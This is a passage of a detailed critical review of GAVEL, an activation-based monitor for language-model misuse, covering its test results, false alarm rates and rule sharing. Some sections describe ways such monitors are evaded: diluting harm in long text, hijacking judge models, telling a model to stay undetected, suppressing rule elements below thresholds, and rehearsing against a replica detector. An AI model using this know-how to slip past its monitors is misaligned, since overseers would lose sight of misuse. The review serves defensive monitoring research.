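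Dilution also weakens many newer text monitors. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 versions of current moderation models. The share of harmful passages detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points as the text grew from about 250 words to about 32,000. Llama Guard 4's detection rate fell from 56% to 7%, while the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard's fell only from 84% to 69%.

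To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, the researchers also filled long texts with copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell from 85% to 68% with this filler, and from 76% to 25% with harmless filler. Dilution works through attention, which GAVEL's detector also relies on. The model makes its decision at the final token. As the harmless text grows, that token's attention to the harmful passage falls to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level, and the score for "unsafe" drops.

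That explanation suggests that checking the text in pieces would be an easy remedy. Chen and colleagues did this with settings chosen for the text's length and for whether it was a prompt or a reply, and the average result for six moderation models improved by 22% without retraining. Checking in pieces takes more computation, and it could still miss a harm spread thinly over many messages.

The remedy would add little for some newer judges. In the tests in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught cyberattack requests slightly more often in long prompts than in short ones, even though the long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The cheaper Flash Lite missed 55% of the requests in long prompts, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13%. A larger judge doesn't always catch more requests, but not all judges collapse under dilution as GPT-4 did.

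GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so it is an old judge by late 2026, but a newer model won't necessarily solve the problem. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes tests of seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. An operator therefore has to test the particular judge on sessions as long as those it will monitor.

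Hijacking also remains a problem. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make gpt-oss-safeguard disobey a higher-priority instruction. The larger version resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both worse than the general-purpose models OpenAI built them from. Those tests used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so the rates may differ when the models are used as judges. Young found a related failure in two moderation classifiers, which sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

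### When the model tries to be subtle

The third disguise best tests whether activations reveal misuse that careful wording hides. The attacker told the model that it was being monitored and should achieve its goal undetected. GAVEL's mean TPR was 0.95 and GPT-4's was 0.84, so GPT-4 did far better than it did against dilution. Delusions and anti-LGBTQ content account for about 80% of the gap. The means for the other seven categories are 0.94 for GAVEL and 0.91 for GPT-4.

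GPT-4 caught 91% of tax scams, compared with 71% for GAVEL, and it caught all of them when it wasn't given the rule definitions. GAVEL's tax rule requires a threat, and a model writing a subtle scam might well leave threats out or soften them until GAVEL no longer detects them. GPT-4 could still recognise the scam from the text as a whole.

Google's tests with Gemini also had mixed results for disguised attacks. When another model hid the attacks in stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, missed 21% of them, and Google's selected probe missed 42%. When the disguise was a jailbreak from a public list, the judge missed 9% and the probe missed 2%. A story may keep the request's meaning clear to a good reader but produce activations unlike any in the probe's training data.

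A model computes its activations from the text it is given, so a good enough reader could find in that text anything the activations reveal about the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the GAVEL team's main test conversations, so Mistral-7B, the monitored model, had no hidden plan of its own for GAVEL to discover. Activations may still make it possible to extract the information much more easily and with much less computation. They also depend on the model's training, so they can reveal something about the model itself, as they did when Anthropic probed its sleeper agents.

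### Covert advertising in medical advice

To test a subtler kind of misuse, Rozenfeld and colleagues told a model to promote a particular medical service while pretending to give unbiased advice. They ran GAVEL and GPT-4 as monitors on 250 conversations with covert promotion and 100 without it. GAVEL caught 73% of the covert cases, compared with 24% for GPT-4. GAVEL raised one false alarm and GPT-4 raised none, but that difference is too small to be meaningful.

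The gap in detection is much too large to be chance. It may partly reflect how readily each monitor raised an alarm, since a judge that never raises a false alarm could probably flag more cases without raising too many. The team didn't report results from adjusting GPT-4's instructions to make it flag more. Google tried eight other prompts for its Gemini judges and found no significant improvement, so rewording may not be enough.

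More importantly, the monitors may not have had access to the same information. If the monitored model had the instruction to promote the service in its context, its activations would reflect that instruction, so a fair comparison would let GPT-4 read it too. GPT-4 should then be able to spot the promotion easily. Anyone who can read a model's activations can normally read its instructions as well, so an operator would rarely have to rely on the reply alone.

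Still, the test reflects a weakness that newer judges share. Yang and colleagues' judges often missed influenced answers, which also look reasonable on the surface and contain nothing easy to quote as evidence. If a company can't get its judge to catch disguised misuse, a monitor that catches 73% at a 1% false alarm rate would be well worth having.

### An attacker who aims at the elements

None of the three disguises targets GAVEL itself. An attacker who knows the rules could try to get the harmful result while keeping a required element below its threshold. Rozenfeld and colleagues call this a "CE-level jailbreak" and leave it to future work.

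GAVEL argues that misuse should be hard to disguise because the elements named in a rule are what make the misuse effective. A tax scam frightens people into paying, so an attacker who suppresses the threat also weakens the scam. This argument is reasonable, but it is not an experimental result. It also depends on the rule naming something the misuse can't do without. Tax scams that promise a refund, for example, need no threat.

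The stealth test is the closest thing to evidence on this point, and it isn't encouraging. Telling the model to avoid detection raised the share of tax scams that GAVEL missed from 14% to 29%, even though the instruction didn't say which elements to avoid. In the other eight categories GAVEL did about as well as before or better, so the argument may hold for most of the rules. The team didn't report whether the missed tax scams would still have fooled anyone.

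An attacker can also keep the threat and suppress only the detector's response to it. Sadhu and colleagues used their concept vector to choose the best of several candidate answers, and an attack designed with full access to the model's internals removed the benefit. GAVEL's detector might be harder to evade than a single vector. But if GAVEL's rules and excitation datasets are public, an attacker can train a similar detector on any model that is free to download and practise against it in private.

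The long window helps the defender because the attacker has to keep an element below its threshold at every token of the conversation, and one token above the threshold is enough to complete the rule. This is difficult in a romance scam that runs for weeks, and much easier in a five-sentence phishing email.

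## How many false alarms does each approach raise?

GAVEL's long window makes it harder for an attacker to evade detection, but it also creates more chances to flag harmless conversations. Rozenfeld and colleagues write that an activation monitor needs a low false positive rate to be viable. GAVEL raised almost no false alarms in their main test, but when they ran it on ordinary chatbot conversations, it flagged 8.8% of them, more than any detector they compared it with.

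### The nine-category test

The main test covers the nine kinds of misuse that the rules describe, grouped into three domains: cybercrime (phishing and SQL injection), psychological harm (delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, election propaganda and racism) and scam automation (tax, romance and online-shop scams). GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations of each kind, and GPT-5 checked them. The team used 50 of each kind to choose thresholds and the other 100 for testing. The monitored model was Mistral-7B.

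The harmless conversations, 500 for each kind, stay close to the misuse in subject. For racism they include questions about the history and culture of particular ethnic groups, which should catch out a monitor that reacts to ethnicity alone. (The paper gives the total as 14,950 conversations, but nine sets of 650 come to 5,850. Since 14,950 is exactly 23 times 650, someone may have multiplied by the number of cognitive elements instead of the number of categories.)

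The team also ran the methods on 1,000 ordinary conversations from two public collections: UltraChat, which has conversations between a user and an AI assistant, both played by AI models, and DialogSum, which has everyday conversations between people. In the table, the first three columns of figures are averages over the nine kinds of misuse, and the last two are false positive rates on the ordinary conversations.

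| Method | AUC | Balanced accuracy | FPR, related subjects | FPR, UltraChat | FPR, DialogSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| Category classifier on activations | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| RepBending | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
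| Circuit breakers | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| CAST | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Perspective | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| JBShield | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

GAVEL has the best averages for AUC and balanced accuracy. Its false positive rate on related subjects was 2% for election propaganda and tax scams and rounded to zero for the other seven kinds of misuse. OpenAI's tool raised just as few false alarms, but mainly because it missed most of the misuse. In their conference slides, Rozenfeld and colleagues give only the three averages and leave out the results on ordinary conversations.

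### Where the rivals did better

GAVEL's weakest category is tax scams, where its balanced accuracy is 0.92, while Llama Guard, RepBending and the category classifier all reached 0.99. RepBending also beat GAVEL on phishing, SQL injection and online-shop scams, so it did better in four of the nine categories. RepBending's overall average is low because it caught only 15% of the delusional conversations and 1% of the election propaganda. Over the other seven categories, RepBending and GAVEL both average 0.97.

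The category classifier is the most useful comparison because it uses the same attention outputs as GAVEL and differs mainly in what it was trained to recognise. Most of its shortfall against GAVEL comes from two categories. On phishing, it flagged 35% of the harmless conversations, and on election propaganda, it flagged 12% and missed more than a third of the misuse. Over the other seven categories, it and GAVEL both average 0.96. On online-shop scams, its AUC was 1.00 but its balanced accuracy was only 0.89, which means it ranked the conversations almost perfectly but its threshold was badly set.

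Those two failures support the argument for smaller concepts, since a classifier trained on phishing conversations could plausibly react to any talk of phishing. However, the team trained this one only on misuse dialogues, so it learned to distinguish phishing from racism, but not from innocent questions about phishing. The comparison is even-handed, because GAVEL had no harmless training conversations either, but it leaves out the best category probes. Schwarz, and Kale and Vishwanath, got much better precision by adding harmless examples on matching topics. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) had already found simple probes competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy, false positive rates and generalisation.

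### Llama Guard's figures

Llama Guard's published balanced accuracy of 0.93 is probably too high. On election propaganda, Rozenfeld and colleagues report that it caught 66% of the misuse and flagged 7% of the harmless conversations. Balanced accuracy should then be

(0.66 + 0.93) / 2 = 0.795,

but the paper gives 0.88. Plain accuracy would be

(66 + 465) / 600 = 0.885.

The other categories show the same pattern, so the column seems to contain plain accuracy, which makes a monitor that misses a lot of misuse look better than it is.

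The AUC column, which averages 0.87, appears to contain the true balanced accuracies. For a monitor that answers only yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy, provided that a tie between a violation and a harmless conversation counts as half a win. This reading would resolve the impossible combination of figures for delusions. It would mean that Llama Guard caught about a quarter of those conversations, not 73%, and that its average true positive rate was 0.79.

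So GAVEL's criticism that moderation tools miss psychological harms and scams has more support than the published balanced accuracies suggest. The tax result is unchanged, because it is 0.99 in both columns.

The AUCs also aren't directly comparable across methods. GAVEL and the category classifier give scores, so their AUCs cover every possible threshold. The AUCs of RepBending, circuit breakers and OpenAI's tool are almost identical to their balanced accuracies, which suggests that the team had only yes-or-no verdicts from them. Balanced accuracy is the fairer comparison once Llama Guard's figure is corrected.

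### Methods built for another job

RepBending and circuit breakers raise no alarms, so to score them as detectors, Rozenfeld and colleagues gave each altered model a harmful prompt and asked it to repeat the text. A judge model decided whether it had repeated the prompt, which counted as a miss, or refused, which counted as a detection. The team says this follows the original authors' methods. It's a reasonable way to get a score, but a model that will copy out propaganda might still decline to write it, so the score is only loosely related to how well these methods prevent misuse.

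JBShield is designed to detect jailbreaks, and a scam conversation may not contain one. It caught 28% of the misuse on average, but this is weak evidence of how well it detects jailbreaks. The team also joined all the turns of each conversation into a single string for the methods that expect one complete text, while GAVEL and the category classifier processed the conversation token by token. A method designed for single prompts may do badly on a long dialogue joined this way.

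Of the methods compared with GAVEL, only the category classifier, Llama Guard and GPT-4 have scores that can be taken roughly at face value, but the paper doesn't give GPT-4's false alarm rate on ordinary conversations.

The paper also includes one harmless conversation that every baseline flagged and GAVEL didn't, an ordinary tutorial on database queries. The authors suspect that the baselines reacted to a remark that a badly formed query "might return arbitrary results". The example illustrates the difference between discussing a bad query and deliberately writing one, but it isn't typical. Four of the eight baselines each flagged at most two of the 500 SQL conversations, a false positive rate that rounds to zero.

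### Ordinary conversations

Most of the methods raised fewer false alarms on ordinary conversations from UltraChat than on related conversations, which were chosen to resemble misuse, as one would expect. The difference was largest for Legilimens, an activation-based moderator that the team tested on Llama 2. It flagged 70% of the related conversations and almost none of the ordinary ones. GAVEL raised more false alarms on the ordinary conversations, flagging 8.8% of them compared with about 0.4% of the related ones.

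If the 1,000 ordinary conversations were split evenly, 8.8% is 44 out of 500, and the true rate is plausibly between about 7% and 12%. The category classifier's 3% would be 15 out of 500, with a plausible range of 2% to 5%. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On DialogSum, GAVEL flagged 0.8%, which is better than most of the other approaches, but the classifier's rate there rounds to zero.

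UltraChat is more relevant to anyone running a chatbot, because DialogSum's speakers aren't asking an assistant to do anything. That difference may also explain the gap in false alarms. Four of the nine rules require "create content", and UltraChat's users often ask for articles, stories and emails. If such a conversation also mentions personal details, it meets the phishing rule.

 The number of rules matters too. In the category test, a harmless conversation about elections probably counted as a false alarm only if the election rule fired, whereas an ordinary conversation can set off any of the nine. If each rule wrongly fired on 1% of conversations, independently of the others, the combined rate would be

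1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.086,

which is almost exactly the UltraChat figure. An organisation that adopted 100 shared rules, each with a false positive rate of only 0.1%, would wrongly flag about 9.5% of its conversations on the same assumption. A library of rules therefore needs much better precision from each rule than a test of one rule at a time would suggest.

Calibration may also have contributed. The team chose its thresholds using misuse conversations and dialogues written for particular elements, so nothing in that process would have raised a threshold because it was too low for ordinary chat. GAVEL records which rule fired and on which tokens, so these explanations would be easy to check, but the paper doesn't break the 8.8% down by rule.

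### From rates to alerts

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 conversations involve misuse and that GAVEL catches 95 of them, close to its average in the tests. The other 99,900 are harmless. At the UltraChat rate GAVEL would raise

0.088 × 99,900 ≈ 8,791

false alarms, so only 95 of 8,886 alerts, or 1.1%, would be real. At the DialogSum rate there would be 799 false alarms, and 10.6% of alerts would be real. The table adds the two closest rivals, using their average true positive rates from the nine-category test.

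| Monitor and rate used | Misuse caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL, UltraChat | 95 | 8,791 | 1.1% |
| GAVEL, DialogSum | 95 | 799 | 10.6% |
| Category classifier, UltraChat | 91 | 2,997 | 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 4, either collection | 79 | 999 | 7.3% |

These shares depend heavily on how common misuse is. If misuse were ten times as common, at one conversation in 100, the share of GAVEL's alerts that are real would rise to about 10% at the UltraChat rate and 55% at the DialogSum rate. On a public chatbot with mostly honest users, misuse might be far rarer than one conversation in 1,000, and then almost every alert would be false.

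Whether an operator can accept an 8.8% false alarm rate depends on what an alert does. If it ends the session, as in the paper's example of the fake tax call, GAVEL would cut off about one ordinary chat in eleven, too many for a company to tolerate for long. The rate isn't unreasonable for a first filter, since Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5% of traffic to a second check. If a second check cleared 99% of GAVEL's false alarms and kept all the real ones, about 88 false alarms would remain beside the 95 real ones.

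The operator could also raise the thresholds and accept missing some misuse. GAVEL's AUC of 0.99 doesn't show how much misuse that would miss, because AUC depends little on performance at very low false positive rates. Suppose 1% of harmless conversations score higher than every violation and the other 99% score lower than every violation. The AUC is 0.99, but any threshold that catches a violation also flags at least 1% of the harmless conversations. With misuse at one in 1,000, at least nine alerts in ten would be false. A more useful figure would be the share of misuse that GAVEL still catches when it flags, say, one harmless conversation in 1,000, but Rozenfeld and colleagues don't report it.

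### How much 500 conversations can show

A monitor that flags none of 500 harmless conversations may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in 500 independent conversations is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006,

so a rate of up to 0.6% would be quite compatible with a perfect result. That would still mean about 600 false alarms in 100,000 conversations, against 95 real ones. And a published rate of 0.00 may conceal one or two false alarms, because two out of 500 is 0.4%. With two, the upper limit rises to about 1.3%.

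For at least half of the alerts in the example above to be real, the false positive rate would have to be 0.095% or lower. Showing that a detector meets this rate would take around 3,200 harmless conversations with no false alarms. The nine categories have 4,500 related conversations in total, but GAVEL flagged about 20 of them, and they aren't a sample of what users actually type.

The detection estimates are even less precise, because each is based on only 100 conversations. With a measured true positive rate of 95%, the true rate could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. For tax scams, measured at 86%, it could be between 78% and 91%. Chance could easily explain small leads in single categories, such as RepBending's 0.99 against GAVEL's 0.97 on phishing, but it is a less likely explanation for the gap on tax scams.

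### One rule, three false alarm rates

The paper reports different false positive rates for the same rules in different experiments.

| Rule | Main comparison | Comparison with GPT-4 | Ablation, attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-shop scam | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Racism | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Election propaganda | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Tax scam | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The smaller differences don't matter much, but a rate of 14% means 70 false alarms in 500 conversations, and the main comparison had at most two. If both experiments used the same conversations, sampling can't explain the gap, so the detector or its thresholds must have changed. The detection rates also suggest a change, since GAVEL caught 94% of the tax scams in the ablation and about 86% in the other two experiments.

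Rozenfeld and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Training a neural network starts from random weights, so two detectors trained on the same texts will differ somewhat, and a small difference in an element's probabilities could push many conversations over a threshold. If that is what happened, anyone following the published recipe might get an online-shop rule that flags almost nothing, or one that flags a seventh of legitimate customer support conversations. The thresholds might instead have differed for a mundane reason, such as the team running the ablation before it had finished calibrating. Training the detector ten times and publishing the spread would settle the question with little effort.

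The ablation's 1.0% on general harmless data is odd too, since it is close to the DialogSum result and nowhere near the UltraChat one.

### Were the harmless conversations hard enough?

The comparison with GPT-4 gives some idea of how difficult the related conversations were. When GPT-4 was given the definitions behind the phishing rule, its false-alarm rate on the harmless phishing-related conversations was 0.00. A charity's newsletter that asks readers to click a link would satisfy those definitions, so the set presumably contains very few messages like it. GAVEL's rate of zero on phishing therefore shows that it can avoid flagging innocent discussion of the subject, but not how often it would flag honest marketing, which is the false alarm many companies would actually encounter.

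CAST's result also suggests that the tax scams and the harmless tax conversations were easier to separate than their shared subject implies. CAST flagged 40% of the scams and 91% of the harmless conversations, with an AUC of 0.08. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.92, so it separated the two groups very well but generally scored the harmless conversations higher. It was evidently responding to some clear difference in the activations other than harm, perhaps because the model plays a tax official in one group and answers a customer's questions in the other. GAVEL may have benefited from the same difference.

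Schwarz's matched requests, on which concept vectors did badly, were a harder test. GAVEL would be well worth testing on similar pairs, such as a real shop's support chat and a fake one that makes the same requests. The rules might do better than the vectors did, or they might flag both chats.

GPT-4.1 wrote both the misuse and the harmless test conversations, so its style alone can't distinguish them. But it also wrote the short texts used to train the detector to recognise its elements. A detector that learned threats from GPT-4.1 may find GPT-4.1's threats unusually easy to recognise, and a human scammer's threats harder. GAVEL also caught between 76% and 98% of the violations in three public datasets from other sources, using newly generated elements and rules. The paper reports no false positive rates for these tests, so they don't show how precise GAVEL is on such data.

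Conference reviewers rarely rerun experiments, so ICLR's acceptance doesn't confirm the numbers. No other group seems to have published a replication by early December 2026. Rozenfeld and colleagues have released their code and datasets, so others could check the 8.8% or the 14% without rebuilding the system.

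## Can the rules be reused across models, languages and organisations?

Other organisations should also be able to run GAVEL on their own models with the code and datasets that the GAVEL team released. They can reuse the rules and excitation datasets that Rozenfeld and colleagues call "model-agnostic", but they have to redo several other parts.

| Part of GAVEL | Can the owner of another model reuse it? |
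|---|---|
| Rules | Yes |
| Excitation datasets | Yes |
| Dialogues for setting thresholds | Yes |
| Recorded activations | No |
| Trained detector | No |
| Thresholds | No |
| Choice of layers | Only as a starting point |

The simple threat probe described earlier shows why a detector trained on one model doesn't transfer to another. It subtracts the second activation number from the first, and a positive result means a threat. Suppose another model represents the same sentences with the two numbers swapped. A threat at (4, 3) in the first model is at (3, 4) in the second, so the probe outputs −1 and classifies it as harmless. The probe would get every sentence wrong, even though threats and harmless sentences are just as far apart in the second model. The software might not report an error. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B both have 32 layers with 4,096 numbers in each, so a detector trained on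 one would run on the other's activations and return meaningless probabilities.

Training a new detector takes little computing. The team's 23 elements have 6,900 short texts in total. If the model writes 50 tokens for each text, it generates 345,000 tokens, which would take about three hours on one graphics card at the speed the team measured for Mistral-7B. The texts are also cheap to produce, since GPT-4.1 wrote them. Most of the work is in choosing useful concepts and checking that the texts express them, and organisations can share that work.

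A business that rents a closed model would need the provider's help. The provider could accept rules and example texts from the business, train the detector and return only the alerts, without revealing anything about the model's internals.

### Four small models

Rozenfeld and colleagues used the same texts and rules on Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B, and report that GAVEL worked on all four. This is decent evidence that the texts can be reused across models, because the four models come from different companies. The paper plots one weighted accuracy figure for each model and kind of misuse, but gives separate true and false positive rates only for Mistral-7B. An operator running GAVEL on Qwen3-8B therefore can't tell from the paper how many false alarms to expect.

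The smaller or weaker models sometimes produced noisier activations. The paper argues that the rules compensated "by acting as an ensemble", meaning that several imperfect detectors together can be more reliable than one. This depends on the rule, because accepting any one of several elements makes up for missed ones, while requiring all of them makes the misses worse (though it reduces false alarms). Suppose a noisy detector finds each element in 80% of the conversations that contain it, with independent mistakes. The tax rule needs both of its elements, so it would catch only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the scams. The phishing rule needs "create content" and any one of three others. If a message contains all three, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.2³, or 99%, so the rule would catch about 0.8 × 0.99 = 79%.

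The four models tested all have about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Size alone probably wouldn't stop GAVEL from working, since Anthropic and Google both run probes on much bigger commercial models. But a larger model gives GAVEL's detector more numbers to read for each token. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8,192 numbers in each, so a detector reading the same share of the layers would take in 286,720 numbers per token, five times as many as for Mistral-7B. If the detector still had 300 texts per element to learn from, the team might have to read fewer layers or write more texts.

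The rules could be harder to apply to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A model might write, "This looks like a tax scam, and the user wants me to threaten someone, so I should refuse." If the detector found both "taxation" and "threaten" in that reasoning, the tax rule would fire on a refusal. An operator could set GAVEL to ignore the reasoning, but would lose the chance to catch a plan before the model acts on it. Qwen3-8B has a reasoning mode, but the paper reports no results for it.

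One of the team's outside datasets, ReasoningShield, comes from a project on checking the reasoning of reasoning models. GAVEL detected 97% of the dataset's political-risk samples, but the paper doesn't say whether those samples included the reasoning. Even if they did, monitoring a small model while it processes another model's reasoning is a different test from monitoring a reasoning model while it generates its own.

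### English examples, Spanish and Mandarin conversations

SC Media reported that activation analysis is "language-independent", unlike analysis of tokens, and the team called GAVEL "Language-Agnostic" in its conference slides. The evidence is a test on Mistral-7B with four randomly chosen kinds of misuse, using a detector trained only on English texts. Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate.

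| Misuse | English | Spanish | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.00 |
| Phishing | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.01 |
| Delusions | 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.01 |
| Tax scam | 0.86 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.00 |

The mean true positive rate is about 93% in English, 96% in Spanish and 92% in Mandarin, even though the detector had seen no Spanish or Mandarin examples. These results support the team's view that a community could write its texts in one widely used language.

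The tax scam results are puzzling, though, because GAVEL caught 11 or 12 percentage points more of these scams in Spanish and Mandarin than in English. If each test had 100 scams, as the main English test did, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the threats were blunter in the Spanish and Mandarin versions, which would make those scams easier to detect and make GAVEL seem to work better across languages than it does. The paper doesn't explain how the team produced those versions.

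Three languages are also too few to show that a method works in any language, and these three have a great deal of text online. A model trained on little Swahili or Khmer may represent a threat in those languages less clearly. It may also write less convincing scams in them, so the risk could fall along with the chance of detection, but nobody has shown that they fall at the same rate. Hate speech is a further difficulty because it often relies on slurs and coded phrases that have no English equivalent. English examples can only help with these if the model itself represents them as hateful. The drop on anti-LGBTQ content might reflect this, though it is small.

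SC Media's contrast with token-based analysis is fair for a list of forbidden English words, but much less so for a judge model, which can read Spanish and Mandarin well. The team didn't run GPT-4 on these conversations, so the test doesn't show that GAVEL has any advantage over a judge model in other languages.

### The rules that security teams already share

Rozenfeld and colleagues want a community to maintain GAVEL's rules in the way that security teams maintain rules for Snort and YARA. A YARA rule describes a pattern in a file. This invented one looks for a fake invoice program that steals passwords:

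```
rule Fake_Invoice {
  strings:
    $name = "invoice_viewer.exe"
    $steal = "upload_saved_passwords"
  condition:
    $name and $steal
}
```

YARA searches a file for the two strings and reports a match if it finds both. Anyone with a copy of the rule can scan their own files with it. The Eclectic Light Company's *Yara rules* (2025) credits the format to Victor Alvarez of the malware-scanning service VirusTotal and notes that Apple uses such rules in XProtect, the malware protection built into macOS.

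Snort does a similar job for network traffic. A Snort rule names an action, the traffic to inspect and the pattern to find, for example "alert if a request to a web server contains /fake-login.php". GAVEL's rules are closer to Snort's in pairing a condition with an action, and closer to YARA's in joining named parts with AND and OR.

Sharing has made YARA a standard tool, but the shared rules are in poor condition. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen (2026), in *Mining the YARA Ecosystem*, collected 8.4 million rules, many of them copies, from 1,853 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. Ten authors accounted for 80% of the rules that other people adopted. The median repository had been inactive for 782 days, and a rule typically took 4.2 years to spread to other repositories after it first appeared. There were plenty of rules for ransomware but few for the programs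 that criminals use to first get into a system.

The most important finding for GAVEL is that well-written rules can still perform poorly, which only testing can reveal. An automatic checker gave the rules an average score of 99.4 out of 100 for how well people had written them. But when the researchers ran rules on real malicious and harmless software, they found many false alarms and a low detection rate.

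GAVEL's team expects sharing to improve coverage and quality over time. The YARA study suggests that this will happen only if someone tests the rules, removes the bad ones and keeps the rest up to date. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues quote Florian Roth, who created YARA Forge, a curated collection, after seeing people gather every rule they could find and be disappointed by the results. A GAVEL library would probably need a similar curator from the start.

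### Where the comparison with YARA fails

A string of bytes is the same on every computer, so if the fake invoice rule matches a file in Tel Aviv, it also matches that file in Toronto. If the rule wrongly flags a real invoice program, anyone can reproduce the mistake, fix the rule and share the fix.

GAVEL's rules don't work like this, because the meaning of "threaten" depends on what each detector has learned to classify as a threat. Two companies could run the same tax rule on the same conversation and get different results. The fault might lie in the rule, the texts, the thresholds or one company's training run, and the community shares only the first two. The online-shop rule's false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 14% within the GAVEL paper alone, so it could vary considerably between companies with different models.

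Adding elements can cause trouble too, because each training text counts as a negative example of every element but its own. Suppose one team shares 300 texts for "threaten", another shares 300 for "extort", and both sets contain sentences such as "Pay or I'll tell your boss". If such sentences are equally common in the two sets, half are labelled as threats and half as something else. The average training penalty for the "threaten" output is then

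−½ ln(p) − ½ ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when the probability p is 0.5. With two more overlapping sets, for "coerce" and "blackmail", it would be lowest at 0.25. A company that downloaded all four would get much lower "threaten" scores for these sentences than one that downloaded only the first, and would have to set its thresholds again. A shared vocabulary therefore needs someone to merge or separate overlapping concepts before people train on them.

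This also affects the team's hope that regulators could use GAVEL. The slides show a "Gov. Standard v1.0" among the public rule sets that a model's owner might adopt. Two companies could install that standard faithfully and still have monitors that behave differently. A regulator would have to specify test conversations and acceptable error rates as well as the rules, and the tests might matter more than the rules.

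GAVEL may have two advantages over YARA. First, research that Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues cite suggests that simple indicators such as internet addresses and file fingerprints go out of date quickly, while descriptions of an attacker's behaviour last longer. A rule about threats and tax describes behaviour, so it should survive a change of wording that would defeat a rule about particular strings. Second, a malware author who alters one string escapes a YARA rule everywhere, whereas a prompt that gets past GAVEL on one model may fail on another. This second advantage is a guess, since nobody seems to have tested whether such prompts also work on other models.

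### Writing rules from a description

To reduce the work of building a library, the GAVEL team released a tool that writes elements, rules and excitation datasets from a description in ordinary language. The user first describes the scenario in a chat, covering how the two sides talk, whether the misuse takes the form of instructions or conversation, and which policy it would break. Language models then look through the existing elements, propose a rule, and write excitation texts for any element that is missing. A judge model checks the rule and the texts. At the same time, language models plan variations of the misuse and write conversations for testing the new rule.

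The tool's reuse of existing elements should reduce the overlap problem, but people still need to use their judgement because the rule and the test conversations both come from the same description. If a user describes tax scams that threaten people and forgets the ones that promise refunds, the tool could write a rule that requires a threat and then test it on conversations full of threats. The rule would pass the test but miss the refund scams.

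Tests on other people's data are more informative. The team applied the tool to samples from three public datasets, giving it only their descriptions.

| Dataset and subject | TPR |
|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, guidance on phishing | 0.76 |
| ReasoningShield, political risk | 0.97 |
| ToxiGen, hate speech about ethnicity or race | 0.91 |
| ToxiGen, homophobia | 0.98 |

The ToxiGen results are the most encouraging because that dataset was designed to include hate speech without obvious slurs. The phishing results were the weakest. Giving advice on how to phish may produce different activations from writing a phishing email, which would make the advice harder to detect.

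GAVEL doesn't report false positive rates for these datasets, which is a serious omission. A rule consisting of "ethnoracial identity" alone might catch nearly all of ToxiGen's racist statements, but it would also flag every harmless statement about ethnicity. Automatically generated rules are especially likely to be too broad, because the tool has to cover a description, and nothing penalises it for covering too much unless it is also given harmless examples.

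GAVEL Studio, the team's rule editor, can show which elements the detector found in a conversation and where. This would help with the problems above. If a rule fired on a real shop's support chat, for example, the user could see whether "personal information" or "click/enter" was responsible. The paper doesn't report how well the editor worked for people outside the team.

### Starseer's proposal, and a way round closed models

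At the AI security conference [un]prompted on 3 March 2026, Carl Hurd, co-founder of the security company Starseer, proposed applying security rules to activations in a way very similar to GAVEL. The talk's abstract, in Thinkst's *Glass-Box Security* (2026), describes "semantic tripwires" to replace fragile text filters. The fullest public account of the talk seems to be *Glass-Box Security*, notes that someone else compiled from the transcript.

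According to those notes, Hurd wants to extend YARA with an AI module so that security staff could keep the tools they know. The example rule is for an AI agent that is about to delete files. It fires if the "intent" to delete files is above 0.85 at certain layers and the "strength" is above 0.60. Intent is the cosine similarity between the model's activation and a concept vector for file deletion. Strength is the length of the activation's projection onto that vector, relative to the activation's total length.

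If the notes describe the measures correctly, they are the same number. Take an activation of (3, 4), which has length 5, and a concept vector of (1, 0). The cosine similarity is

(3 × 1 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 1) = 0.6.

The projection has length 3, and 3 divided by 5 is also 0.6, so any activation that passed the first threshold would pass the second. Hurd may have meant the projection's length alone, which would add information, but then a threshold of 0.60 would not be comparable between models whose activations differ in size. Hurd gave the thresholds as illustrations and said that each model needs its own.

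Both Starseer's proposal and GAVEL therefore allow the rule to be shared, but not the calibration. GAVEL is much further along, with a trained detector, published tests and released code. The notes contain no test results for Starseer's proposal, and according to them the YARA module wasn't public at the time of the talk.

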